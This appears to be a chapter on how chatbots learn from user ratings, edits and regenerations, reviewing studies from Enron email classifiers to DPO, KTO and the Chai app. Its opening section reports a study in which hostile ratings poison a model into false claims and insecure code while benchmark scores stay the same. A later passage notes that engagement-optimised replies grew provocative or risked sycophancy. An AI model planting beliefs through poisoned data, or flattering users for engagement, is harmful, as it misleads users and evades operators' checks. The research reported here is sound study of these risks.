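Someone who only rates answers seems to have less power, because the model writes the answers. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested this in the laboratory on open models with about 7 billion weights. In the main experiments, they trained a model on 2,000 rated answers. A simulated attacker rated 200 of these, voting for false or unsafe answers that the model had produced.

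When tested on a false claim about an invented animal, the model chose the claim over the correct answer in 5% of two-option questions before the attack. This rose to 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Random guessing would give 50%, so the weaker version mainly removed the model's ability to pick the correct answer, and the stronger one made it choose the false claim more often than chance. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%.

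The model rarely repeated the false claims when it answered in its own words. The claims about the animal and the financial news had no effect on open answers in tests with up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% were hostile. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them hostile, 16% of open answers contained the false content. The attack worked better on computer code. With only 200 hostile ratings, the model used an insecure setting in 60% of its open-ended solutions, probably because it could already produce the insecure pattern and the ratings only had to make that pattern more likely.

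Honest ratings gave little protection. In the financial news test, 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary ratings did not cancel the hostile ones because the two sets were about different subjects. Thousands of honest people may receive the same spam message and outvote the spammer, but an attacker may be the only person who rates a chatbot's answer about an obscure subject.

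The effect also depended on the training method. The main experiments used a method that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. With another method, which learns from pairs of answers, the false content appeared in only about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones.

The models' scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an operator who checked only such scores before release could miss the attack. Hillel and colleagues did not test any defences or attack a commercial chatbot, whose operator might filter out suspicious ratings before training.

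## 2007 to 2026: what people learn about a system by correcting it

Correcting a system may also teach people how it works. In interactive machine learning, a user corrects a model, soon sees its new output, and corrects it again. Some researchers expect this cycle to improve the user's understanding as well as the model.

Experiments have variously measured whether people can predict a system's behaviour, whether they know the reasons for it, and whether they trust it. Someone may be able to predict that a spam filter will catch the next newsletter from a certain shop without knowing which word or sender is responsible. Learning the reason may also reduce trust, for example when a person discovers that the filter hides mail containing the word "meeting".

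### Correcting the reasons behind a decision

In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) asked 13 students with no computer science background to correct an email classifier's reasons as well as its answers. The experiment, first presented in 2007, used 122 messages that an Enron employee had sorted into four folders. The students wrote their corrections on printouts, spending 15 minutes on each of three kinds of explanation: the rule that had decided the folder, a list of words that counted for or against it, and the most similar message in the training data.

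After each block, the students predicted where the classifier would put a new message. Nearly all predicted correctly when the explanations had been rules or word lists, but only 4 of the 13 did when they had been similar messages. The students also tried to explain why the classifier had put another message in its folder. Most could give a rule and nearly all could give keywords, but only three came close when the explanation had been a similar message.

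These tests used only one message per question. Students could follow some explanations, but because every student both saw explanations and made corrections, the experiment does not show that correcting helped them do so. It also reveals little about trust, which came up in only one of the 499 remarks the researchers categorised.

The researchers then tried using the students' suggestions to train a classifier. One method turned them into limits on the weights of words. It was about 5% less accurate on average than training on the corrected folders alone, partly because students had suggested obvious words, such as "enron" for the Enron News folder, that the classifier had already learned. Another method used the students' keywords to label unsorted mail, which then became extra training data. When this method used suggestions made in response to the word lists, it improved accuracy for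 11 of the 13 students.

*Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* (Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues, 2008) describes a working email program that used a version of the second method. The program showed up to ten keywords for each message and let people add words, remove them or increase their weights. After each edit, it highlighted in red any message whose predicted folder had changed. The researchers obtained usable records from 30 people, who had 40 minutes to work through up to 50 messages.

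For 60% of these people, the keyword changes made the classifier more accurate than their folder corrections alone. The results ranged from a 45% improvement to a 47% decline, so a user could see a change take effect immediately even when it made the classifier less accurate. The participants were sorting strangers' mail, and chose the same folder as the original owner only 64.2% of the time.

### How explanatory debugging works

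In explanatory debugging, the system shows the reasons for a decision and the user corrects those reasons directly. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* with EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email reader and sorts messages about hockey and baseball.

Suppose EluciDebug classifies a hockey message as baseball. When the user selects the message, a panel displays the words that affected the decision. The colour of each word shows which sport it points to, and its size shows how strongly. The panel also shows the program's confidence and compares the number of messages in the two folders, which also affects the decision.

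Another chart has a pair of bars for each word the classifier uses, one for hockey and one for baseball. The user can drag a bar up or down, add a word or remove one. EluciDebug uses naive Bayes, and estimates how common a word is in each topic as

P(word | topic) = (v + n) / (V + N)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs in the topic's training messages, and v is a number of imaginary occurrences, normally 1. N and V are the totals of n and v over all the words the classifier uses. Dragging a bar changes v, so the user's opinion counts as if it were extra data.

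In an invented example, the classifier uses ten words, which occur 40 times in total in each topic's training messages. "Penalty" occurs once in each topic, so its probability is 2/50, or 4%, in both. "Season" occurs twice in hockey and five times in baseball, so its probabilities are 6% and 12%. If the folders are the same size, a message containing "penalty" and "season" once each has a 33% probability of being about hockey.

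The user knows that "penalty" is a hockey word and drags its hockey bar up until v is 7. The probability of "penalty" in hockey rises to 8/56, or 14.3%, while that of "season" falls slightly, to 3/56. The message now has a 61% probability of being about hockey, so the prediction changes. EluciDebug gives the message a grey background and puts green or red arrows beside the numbers that have gone up or down. The user can undo any number of changes. If the user labels more messages later, the program adjusts v to keep the new data from outweighing the earlier correction.

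A spam button shows the user much less. In the earlier "refinance" example, one correction lowered the message's score but left it above the threshold, so a user who saw only which folder the message was in could reasonably conclude that the correction had done nothing. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer shows even less, because if the answers change in a later version, the user can't tell whether that click contributed.

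This can also reduce the amount of feedback. Research on thermostats that learn from their owners, cited by Kulesza and colleagues, found that people were less willing to keep giving feedback to a system that seemed to ignore it.

### What EluciDebug's users understood

Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible. Forty used the full version, and the other 37 used one that gave no explanations and only let them label whole messages. The classifier started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones.

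Afterwards, the participants took a test on a new pair of topics, swimming and tennis. They saw three training messages, then decided how the classifier would label 12 short messages and explained why. The researchers graded only the explanations, because people could have guessed the topics. The table shows the average scores.

| What determined the classifier's answer | Maximum | Labels only | Full version |
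|---|---|---|---|
| A word obviously related to the topic | 8 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| A word not obviously related to it | 8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| The number of messages in each folder | 8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Total, as published | 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

Users of the full version scored 52% higher overall. Most of the difference came from words, such as names or everyday terms, that happened to occur in one topic's training messages. People in both groups could guess that the word "tennis" suggested the topic of tennis, but users of the full version were much better at recognising that an unrelated word could matter too. Few people in either group realised that folder size also affected the decision.

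The test favoured users of the full version because they had a chart of important words in front of them and the others did not, so some of their higher score may come from reading the chart. The experiment did not measure trust. It also could not separate the effects of explanations and word-level corrections, because the full version added both and no group saw the explanations without being able to change them.

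Better understanding did not always produce a better classifier. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier wrongly adds messages to a topic or misses ones that belong there. With the short word lists used during the session, the full version scored 0.85 and the labels-only version 0.77. When the researchers retrained the classifiers using every word in the labelled messages, the full version scored 0.87 and the labels-only version 0.94. The labels-only group understood the classifier less well but trained a better one because they had labelled more messages, an average of 182 each compared with 47 in the other group.

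### Expecting a system to correct itself

Many people think a system will improve even if nobody corrects it. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments with 180 people each. Participants imagined they were testing a program to sort their boss's email, and reviewed its decisions on 20 messages about hockey or baseball. Half saw the three words that had most influenced each decision. Within each half, some gave no feedback, some confirmed or corrected the topic, and others named three words the program should have used.

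The first experiment used a weak model and the second a strong one, which were right on 76.5% and 94.4% of a separate set of test messages, respectively. The researchers told people who gave feedback that the model would learn from it after the 20 messages, but did not update the model during the experiment.

The participants then predicted how the model would classify a message it had already got wrong. Of the 60 people who had given the weak model no feedback, 53% thought it would now get the message right, although nothing could have changed its answer. Some said it would learn from its mistakes. Only 13% correctly explained that it would not improve because it had nothing to learn from.

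Among people who had given feedback, 82% expected a correction, which was reasonable because the researchers had promised an update. The explanations had no clear effect on how much improvement people expected. The experiment suggests that people can understand why a program made a mistake without knowing whether it will make the same mistake again. It involved a simple sorting program, so it does not establish what chatbot users believe about their ratings.

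### How giving feedback affects trust

Smith-Renner and colleagues also asked participants how far they would trust the model to sort their boss's mail. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 4.1 for the weak model and 5.1 for the strong one. People who could give the weak model feedback trusted it more than people who couldn't, even though those who supplied words rated it as less accurate than the no-feedback group did.

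With the strong model, feedback had no consistent effect on trust. However, people who had to supply words without seeing which ones the model used trusted it less than people who got no explanation and gave no feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that users may not want to give detailed feedback if they don't understand why the system needs it.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan found that giving feedback lowered people's trust in a system (*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, 2020). They showed 153 people 90 photographs, in three rounds of 30, with boxes around the faces that a program had supposedly detected. The researchers had actually placed the boxes by hand, with mistakes in 18 photographs. Everyone judged whether the boxes in each photograph were correct. One group also had to fix the boxes, and waited 45 seconds between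 rounds while the system supposedly learned from their corrections.

The people who fixed boxes gave lower estimates of the program's accuracy and trusted it less than those who didn't. This happened whether its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70% or stayed at 80%. The effects were small, accounting for roughly 4% of the variation in the accuracy estimates and 5% in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remembered the mistakes better because they had spent time fixing them. But these people had also done more work, sat through the pauses and heard that the system was learning, which might also explain the difference.

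The follow-up *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated some of these causes by analysing data from 107 people, including two groups from the original experiment. Some participants fixed boxes, while others only marked results as right or wrong. Only some people in each of these conditions were told the system would learn from their feedback. The system was 80% accurate throughout.

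Telling people that the system would learn made no clear difference. People who fixed boxes were more likely to think the program had got worse, but they did not trust it significantly less, and the difference in their accuracy estimates fell just short of statistical significance. The paper's abstract still presents lower trust and perceived accuracy as results of correcting objective errors, a conclusion that rests mainly on the 2020 experiment.

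Honeycutt and colleagues then ran two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, using a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and displayed the five words that most influenced each decision. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the topic and rated the words, and others also chose better words. The researchers found no effect of feedback on trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment.

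The researchers suggest that choosing words felt like expressing a preference, while fixing boxes felt like cleaning up after a faulty program. This is plausible, but the experiments can't isolate the cause because the text program also explained its decisions and the face detector did not.

Smith-Renner's results differed from Honeycutt's 2020 results, perhaps partly because the two studies asked different questions about trust. Smith-Renner's participants considered whether they would trust the model with future mail after a promised update they had not yet seen. Honeycutt's participants rated the reliability of a system whose mistakes they had been fixing for three rounds.

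### Whether lower trust is a mistake

People who trust a system less after correcting it may be judging it more accurately. Suppose a program is right 80% of the time. Someone who lowers their estimate of its accuracy from 90% to 82% has moved closer to the truth, while someone who lowers it from 80% to 70% has moved further away.

Honeycutt and colleagues describe the lower estimates in their 2020 experiment as underestimates. But their main statistical test compares people who fixed boxes with people who didn't, which alone does not show which group was closer to the true figure. Their later experiments give more reason to doubt such estimates. Between the first and last rounds, people's estimates fell for the face detector and rose for the text program, although both programs' accuracy stayed at 80%, so something else must have caused the changes.

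Smith-Renner's results suggest that some loss of trust is justified. Showing people the words behind each decision lowered their trust in the weak model, whose reasons were often poor, but had no general effect on trust in the strong one. Neither team tested whether people then rely on a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

The extra trust that came from giving feedback depended on a promise that the feedback would improve the system. When Smith-Renner and colleagues later applied each person's feedback to the weak model, its accuracy rose from 76.5% to an average of 83.6% with corrected topics and 86.2% with suggested words. People therefore had good reason to expect improvement if the operator used their feedback. If an operator collects corrections but doesn't use them, users may trust the system more even though it hasn't improved.

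### What developers learn from complaints

Developers can look for patterns in complaints by grouping them. The 13 students who corrected Enron mail produced 331 criticisms and suggestions, which Stumpf and colleagues grouped by the change each would require. To check the categories, two researchers independently sorted the same small sample and refined the definitions until they agreed on 82% of the codes.

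About 53% of the suggestions were about which words the classifier should use, and 12% were about how much weight to give them. Another 10% were about processing the text differently, for example by treating forms of the same word as one. Smaller shares were about recognising a first and last name together, or filing a reply with the message it answered.

The researchers also recorded what knowledge the classifier would need in order to use each suggestion. Some suggestions required only general knowledge of English, while others depended on facts about Enron, such as who its chairman was. The researchers estimated that existing learning methods could use about half of the suggestions. The rest, such as a suggestion to file replies with the original message, would require developers to extend the software.

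Grouping complaints can also reveal problems outside the classifier. One student objected that "points" was the only keyword in an explanation. The classifier had used every word in the message, but the explanation showed only the most important ones that also appeared in a similar message, so changing the classifier would not have fixed the explanation.

When thumbs-down ratings come without comments, a chatbot operator has to group them by other information, such as the conversation's subject or the model version. If the share of cooking answers that get a thumbs-down rises from 0.5% to 2% after an update, while other subjects stay the same, staff can read some of the low-rated cooking conversations to look for a common cause. Comparing shares rather than counts keeps them from mistaking a rise in the number of cooking questions for a new fault.

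These groups do not show how common each fault is, because users report only the mistakes they notice, care about and think worth reporting. People who expect the system to correct itself have less reason to report anything, and those who give up after a bad answer may never complain. The experiments on trust can't measure these differences, because the researchers chose who would give feedback and required them to give it.

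Uneven reporting can make the rarer of two faults look more common. Suppose 10,000 chatbot answers include 100 recipes with far too much salt and 1,000 history answers with slightly wrong dates. If users report 20% of the bad recipes but only 1% of the wrong dates, the operator receives 20 complaints about recipes and 10 about dates, although the wrong dates are ten times as common. Someone who carefully checked 500 randomly chosen answers would find, on average, 5 bad recipes and 50 wrong dates.

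## 2019 to 2026: thumbs, regenerated answers and edits

Chatbot users can show what they think of an answer by replying to it, choosing it over another, giving it a thumbs up or down, editing it or asking for a new one. These reactions contain different amounts of information, so developers train on them in different ways.

### A chatbot that asked what it should have said

In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019), Hancock, Bordes and colleagues built a "self-feeding" chatbot that collected new training examples from its own conversations. It made small talk by choosing from about 128,000 stored replies. At each turn, a separate classifier estimated the user's satisfaction from the latest messages. A user who writes "What are you talking about?", for example, has probably just received a bad reply.

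If the estimate was above 0.5, the program continued the conversation and saved the user's message as an example to imitate. If the chatbot mentions a trip to the beach and the user answers "Lucky you, was it warm?", it can learn to give the same reply when somebody else mentions the beach. This works for small talk because both sides play the same role, but a chatbot that answers questions can't learn to answer them by imitating the people who ask.

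If the estimate was below 0.5, the chatbot asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" In a sample of 200 responses to this question, 53% could be used word for word, such as "my favorite food is pizza". The others contained a suggestion, listed several options or gave an instruction, such as telling the chatbot to answer the question about having children. Hancock and colleagues trained the chatbot to predict these responses, without cleaning them up, as a second task alongside choosing replies. Training on one task improved performance on the other.

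In tests, the chatbot had to pick a real person's reply from a list of 20, where random guessing would succeed 5% of the time. After training on 20,000 examples from conversations between people, it was right 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 imitated messages and 60,000 feedback responses raised this to 39.7%. When the chatbot started with all 131,438 examples from human conversations, the same additions raised its accuracy only from 44.7% to 46.3%.

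Training on 20,000 feedback responses helped about as much as training on 60,000 imitated messages. Each feedback response addressed a mistake the chatbot had apparently just made. Retraining the chatbot halfway through collecting feedback, so that later responses concerned its remaining mistakes, added 0.4 percentage points.

Training the chatbot on its own replies lowered its accuracy from 30.3% to 22.7%, even when the classifier judged that users had liked those replies. The classifier was better at finding bad replies, with an F1 score of 0.84 after training on only 1,000 examples. Asking for feedback whenever the chatbot was unsure what to say scored at most 0.56, partly because a chatbot can also be unsure when several replies would be equally good.

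The people in these conversations were paid workers. Ordinary users can ignore a request to write a better reply, and the buttons in later chatbots take much less effort to use.

### Choosing between two answers

ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers to the same prompt and asks which one the user prefers. Developers usually interpret such choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score and assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

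P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

Nobody can observe these scores directly, so developers train a reward model to produce them. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 1.4, and the user picks A. Those scores imply a 27% chance of that choice, so training raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to the remaining 73%. Logistic regression spam filters learn the same way, except that they score one message at a time.

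A comparison shows which answer is better but not whether either is good. In *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that ChatGPT offered two answers that differed only in a capital letter, and that at other times both were completely wrong. A choice between near-identical answers is close to random. A choice between two wrong answers can still be informative, but training will then favour the less bad one.

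Developers then train the chatbot against the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It calculates each answer's score from the chatbot's own probabilities:

score = β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

Here β is a setting. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the chatbot so that the formula gives the users' choices a higher probability. This raises the chatbot's probability of producing the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

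### Learning from a single thumb

In practice, most feedback comes without a second answer to compare, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). DPO can't use a lone thumbs-up or thumbs-down unless the developer finds another answer to pair with the rated one.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that learns from single answers labelled good or bad. The method is based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size.

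KTO calculates a value between 0 and 1 for each answer:

v = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r − z)))

Here r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began, and the reference point, z, is the average of r over answers the model now writes. Training minimizes 1 − v after a thumbs-up, which makes the answer more likely, and v after a thumbs-down, which makes it less likely. For example, if training has doubled an answer's probability, r is 0.69, and with z at 0.2 and β at 1, v is 0.62.

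The formula also determines how much one click can change the model. The effect is proportional to v × (1 − v), which is 0.25 when v is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when v is 0.99. A thumbs-down therefore has little effect on an answer that training has already made much more likely. Logistic regression instead changes most after a surprising label, which made accurate spam filters vulnerable to mistaken labels. A model trained with KTO should be less sensitive to a stray click, but also slower to unlearn a bad answer.

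To compare KTO with DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into separate good and bad examples. KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion weights, even though it was trained without the pairings. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples, which would help an operator that receives many more clicks of one kind than the other. The main comparisons used research datasets, so they did not test KTO on feedback from a product's users, who choose which answers to rate.

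Developers can give thumbs-up and thumbs-down different weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* argues that a thumbs-down should have the stronger effect, because people dislike losses more than they like gains, but its default is equal weights. Users of Meta's BlenderBot 3 could also give a reason for a thumbs-down, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023).

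### Who presses the button

Thumbs ratings understate satisfaction with a chatbot if dissatisfied users are more likely to vote. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 90% of them satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users vote, the operator receives 90 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down, an apparent approval rate of 64%.

Suppose the next version satisfies 95% of users and voting habits stay the same. The operator then receives 95 thumbs-up and 25 thumbs-down. Approval rises by 15 percentage points to 79%, although the share of satisfied users rises by only 5 points.

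A change in who votes can raise approval even when users are no more satisfied. If a new version still satisfies 90% of users, but its warmer tone increases the share of satisfied users who vote to 2%, approval rises from 64% to 78%.

An operator who knew the voting rates could correct the figures. In the first example, each thumbs-up represents 100 satisfied users and each thumbs-down represents 20 dissatisfied ones, so the true totals are 9,000 and 1,000. But the operator has to find out what the users who didn't vote thought to learn those rates.

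Ratings can also be mostly favourable. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, studied Chai, an app in which people talk to characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Chai asks users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. Of these ratings, 84.3% were four stars and 1.6% were one star. Because the app chooses which replies to ask about, users can't rate only those that annoy them. But they can ignore the request, so the high ratings don't show how satisfied everyone was.

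The few low ratings were the useful ones. Irvine and colleagues trained reward models on the star ratings and used the models to choose replies in the app. A model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three stars made conversations 9.8% longer on average, while one that predicted four stars made them only 1.2% longer, which was within the margin of error.

### Three ways to learn from an edit

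When a user edits an answer, the operator has the original text and the version the user preferred. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) examines how a writing or coding assistant could learn from such edits.

Suppose an assistant drafts "Please send me the report by Friday" and the user changes it to "Could you send me the report by Friday". The developer can train the model to imitate the user's version, or treat the two sentences as a preference pair, with the user's version preferred, and train with DPO. The developer can also calculate the edit distance, which is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the draft into the user's version. Here the user replaced one word and inserted another, so the distance is 2, or 0.29 per word of the seven-word draft.

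Training a model to imitate edited answers works well if users fix everything they dislike. If they correct only the worst problem, the model learns to write text that still needs work. Preference pairs require only that the edited version be better than the original, so partial edits do less harm. But the pairs have to cover the kinds of answer the model might write after training, and the method assumes that people tend to edit towards the answer they want.

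To learn from how much users edit, the developer trains a model to predict how much editing an answer would need, then uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give answers with lower predictions. The chatbot could discover better answers than any the users wrote, but it could also move towards unusual answers that need more editing than the model predicts. Misra and colleagues analysed a cautious version of this method mathematically but found it too difficult to implement for their experiments.

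They tested the other methods on summaries and emails. A language model played the user and edited the assistant's text to fit hidden preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". During training, a thorough user applied all the preferences, while a partial user applied only some of them each time. All the tests used a thorough user. The table shows the average amount of editing, so lower is better. A score above 1 means the user made more changes than there were words in the assistant's answer.

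| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on edits | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the corrected text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferred pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one training run | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

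Imitation greatly reduced the editing that summaries needed when the training edits were thorough, but hardly helped when they were partial. DPO made summaries worse when the training edits were thorough, but did better than imitation in the other three tests. Models trained with DPO tended to produce repetitive text, and the researchers had to cut off the repetitions before scoring the answers. Training on both the corrected text and the preference pairs gave by far the best summaries.

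The method in the last row tried the trained models during the test and increasingly used the one whose output had needed the least editing. It never came first but never did very badly. An operator that can't predict how its users will edit might prefer this method.

The simulated users edited text only because it didn't match their preferences. A real person may edit a good email because the meeting has moved, or leave a bad one alone because they decided to call instead. People also copy an answer into another program and edit it there. The assistant would record no edit, so these methods would treat the answer as perfect.

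### What regeneration can mean

When someone regenerates an answer, the operator can record the prompt, the first answer and the request for another. The obvious interpretation is that the first answer was bad. Cloudscape, Amazon's guide to designing software interfaces, gives the example of someone who stops an answer because it is becoming too technical, then regenerates it.

But people also regenerate good answers. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a ChatGPT user called ZhurinovBeket describes making several versions of an answer in order to choose the best. Others are curious what else the chatbot might write. Teaching with AI's *Prompt Engineering* describes a class exercise in which students generate several answers to one prompt and compare them, so a careful student will regenerate even the best answer.

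Some people regenerate an answer because they want a particular change. Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* describes a regeneration button that opens a menu with "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise". When a user picks "Add Details" or "More Concise", the operator learns that they found the answer too short or too long, but when they pick "Try Again", the operator has to guess why they wanted another answer.

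Users may also regenerate an answer for reasons unrelated to the model's writing. In *Extend*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports regularly regenerating answers because of server problems. That user had seen an error message instead of an answer.

Another invented example shows how much error these motives can introduce. Of 10,000 answers, 8,000 are good and 2,000 are bad. Users regenerate half of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones, for a total of 1,400. If the operator labels every regenerated answer as bad, 400 of those 1,400 labels (29%) are wrong. If it labels the other 8,600 answers as good, 1,000 of those labels (12%) are wrong.

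These errors will not be random if people regenerate some kinds of answer mainly to get more choice. Suppose a café owner asks for name ideas, regenerates the answer five times and then picks a name from the first list. The operator records the first five answers as bad, including the one the owner used, and the last as good.

The harm from treating regenerated answers as bad ones depends on how the operator uses the labels. If the operator trains the chatbot to avoid every regenerated answer, the chatbot may become less likely to give good lists of names. If the operator trains a reward model to choose among several answers to the same prompt, people's general tendency to regenerate lists of names matters much less, because it lowers the scores of all the candidates. The reward model can still underrate certain good answers if people regenerate them more than others, for example because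 a surprising first list makes them want to see more.

### Asking whether the new answer was better

The operator can reduce the guesswork by asking the user to compare the new answer with the old one. ChatGPT users have reported seeing the question "Was this response better or worse?" after regenerating an answer. If the user chooses "better", the operator gets a preference pair that ranks the new answer above the old one, and "worse" gives the opposite ranking. A third option, "the same", would suit users who regenerated only out of curiosity. The developer can discard these ties or train the reward model to give the two answers similar scores.

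The question still assumes that the user has seen both answers. *Extend*, posted by a user who could not answer it after a server error, asks for an "other" option. *Reinforcement learning by feedback improvement suggestion* describes the same problem after network failures and points out that "better" could refer to the speed of the response or to its content. An operator can avoid some of these mistakes by not asking when its records show that the first answer failed.

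Even honest votes will usually favour the new answer, because people are more likely to replace a bad answer than a good one. In the invented example, 1,000 of the 1,400 regenerations replaced bad answers and 400 replaced good ones. If the same model writes the new answers and 80% of them are good, 800 users will see an improvement, 80 will see a decline and 520 will see no real difference. Honest "better" votes would then outnumber "worse" votes by ten to one, although the model has not changed.

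The individual comparisons are still useful for training, since users who vote "better" are correctly choosing a good answer over a bad one. But the vote total is misleading if the second answer comes from a different model and the operator uses the votes to compare the two models. For a fair comparison, the operator has to choose at random which model answers first.

The forum posts also illustrate how a small interface change can affect the data. ZhurinovBeket complained that regenerating now removed the earlier answer, and a reply confirmed that the "Try again" button replaces it. People who can no longer return to the first answer may hesitate to regenerate a good one. The answers they choose to replace would then include a larger share of bad ones, even though neither the model nor the users' tastes had changed.

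### Training on retries in the Chai app

Irvine and colleagues tested in a live product whether regenerations, though ambiguous, could improve a chatbot. They used a chatbot with 6 billion weights, further trained on novels and other literature. It wrote four possible replies to each message, and a much smaller reward model chose the one to show. The researchers did not adjust the chatbot's own weights in response to users' behaviour.

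The researchers trained three versions of the reward model. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation after a reply, another whether the user would accept the reply without regenerating it, and the third whether both would happen. Each version served a separate group of new users for 30 days, while another group used the chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Regeneration rate | Users active on day 30 |
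|---|---|---|---|
| User continues the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The percentages are changes relative to the group without a reward model. If 10 in 100 users would normally be active on the thirtieth day, the best version would raise that to about 13. Each of the three figures in the last column has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

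Regenerations were therefore useful, at least for this purpose. The reward model trained on them hardly lengthened conversations, but it raised the number of returning users by twice as much as the model trained on continued conversations did. Combining the two signals produced the largest increase. It is less clear why the method worked. The regeneration rate fell by about the same amount in all three groups, so fewer regenerations can't explain why one group returned more often than another.

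There are other reasons for caution. According to the paper's abstract, conversations became up to 70% longer, but the largest increase in its tables and main results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. The text also has unfilled placeholders in place of some figures. But the 30-day results are complete and come from people using the product for their own reasons.

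Response speed also affected users' behaviour. When the researchers added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6.1% shorter. An operator that labels the last reply in a conversation as bad will therefore sometimes penalise its wording when the user left because of a slow connection.

Chai aimed to entertain people and keep them using the app, so the number who return is a reasonable measure of its success. The test did not measure whether the replies were true, or whether users were later glad they had spent the time.

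### Replies that keep people talking

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested how a chatbot's behaviour changed when they selected its replies for their predicted effect on the user. They used public BlenderBot logs, with 3.1 million bot replies and a similar number of human messages, to train classifiers that predicted a feature of the user's next message, such as its length or tone. Then they had BlenderBot write 20 possible replies and chose the one the classifier scored highest.

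Paid workers compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the new replies won minus the percentage they lost, and how many replies a language model labelled controversial or unfriendly. On such questions about behaviour, its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

| What the classifier predicted about the user's next message | Wins minus losses (percentage points) | Controversial replies (%) | Unfriendly replies (%) |
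|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot, no classifier | – | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| There will be one | −1.0 | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| It will have at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| It will be positive and have at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| It will be joyful and have at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |

Choosing replies that people were likely to answer did not improve results in the comparisons and made controversial replies more common. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chosen replies provoked people into responding. A long message from a user can also be a tirade against the chatbot. The version that aimed for long messages won the most comparisons but was also more unfriendly, so a developer who looked only at the comparisons would have chosen it without noticing the unfriendliness.

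Selecting replies that were likely to make users joyful halved the share of controversial replies and still improved the results of the comparisons. The researchers note, however, that avoiding controversy could prevent people from discussing serious subjects, such as social injustice. A chatbot that always aims for a happy reaction may also avoid unwelcome facts, which can lead to sycophancy.

Most of the versions also asked for information much more often. The original chatbot did so in 32.5% of its replies, and the joyful version in 49%. Asking a question is an easy way to get an answer, but people may tire of a chatbot that keeps asking. The experiment covered only single replies, and the new versions were not released to the public, so the results could not show whether people did tire of the questions.

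These results are compatible with the Chai test, in which rewarding continued conversations brought more users back. Irvine and colleagues counted return visits, while Pang's workers read other people's conversations and judged the replies. Chai's chatbot may also have become more provocative, but Irvine and colleagues did not report measuring this.

### Which chats companies use, and what users can refuse

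Companies' policies on ordinary chats differ, but several treat a rating as permission to use the conversation around it. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says that training on conversations is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts. Users can turn off the setting "Improve the model for everyone" and keep their chat history. This opt-out does not cover sessions in special programmes that give people access for sensitive work, such as cybersecurity. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats while they remain temporary, and by default it does not train on content from its business and education products.

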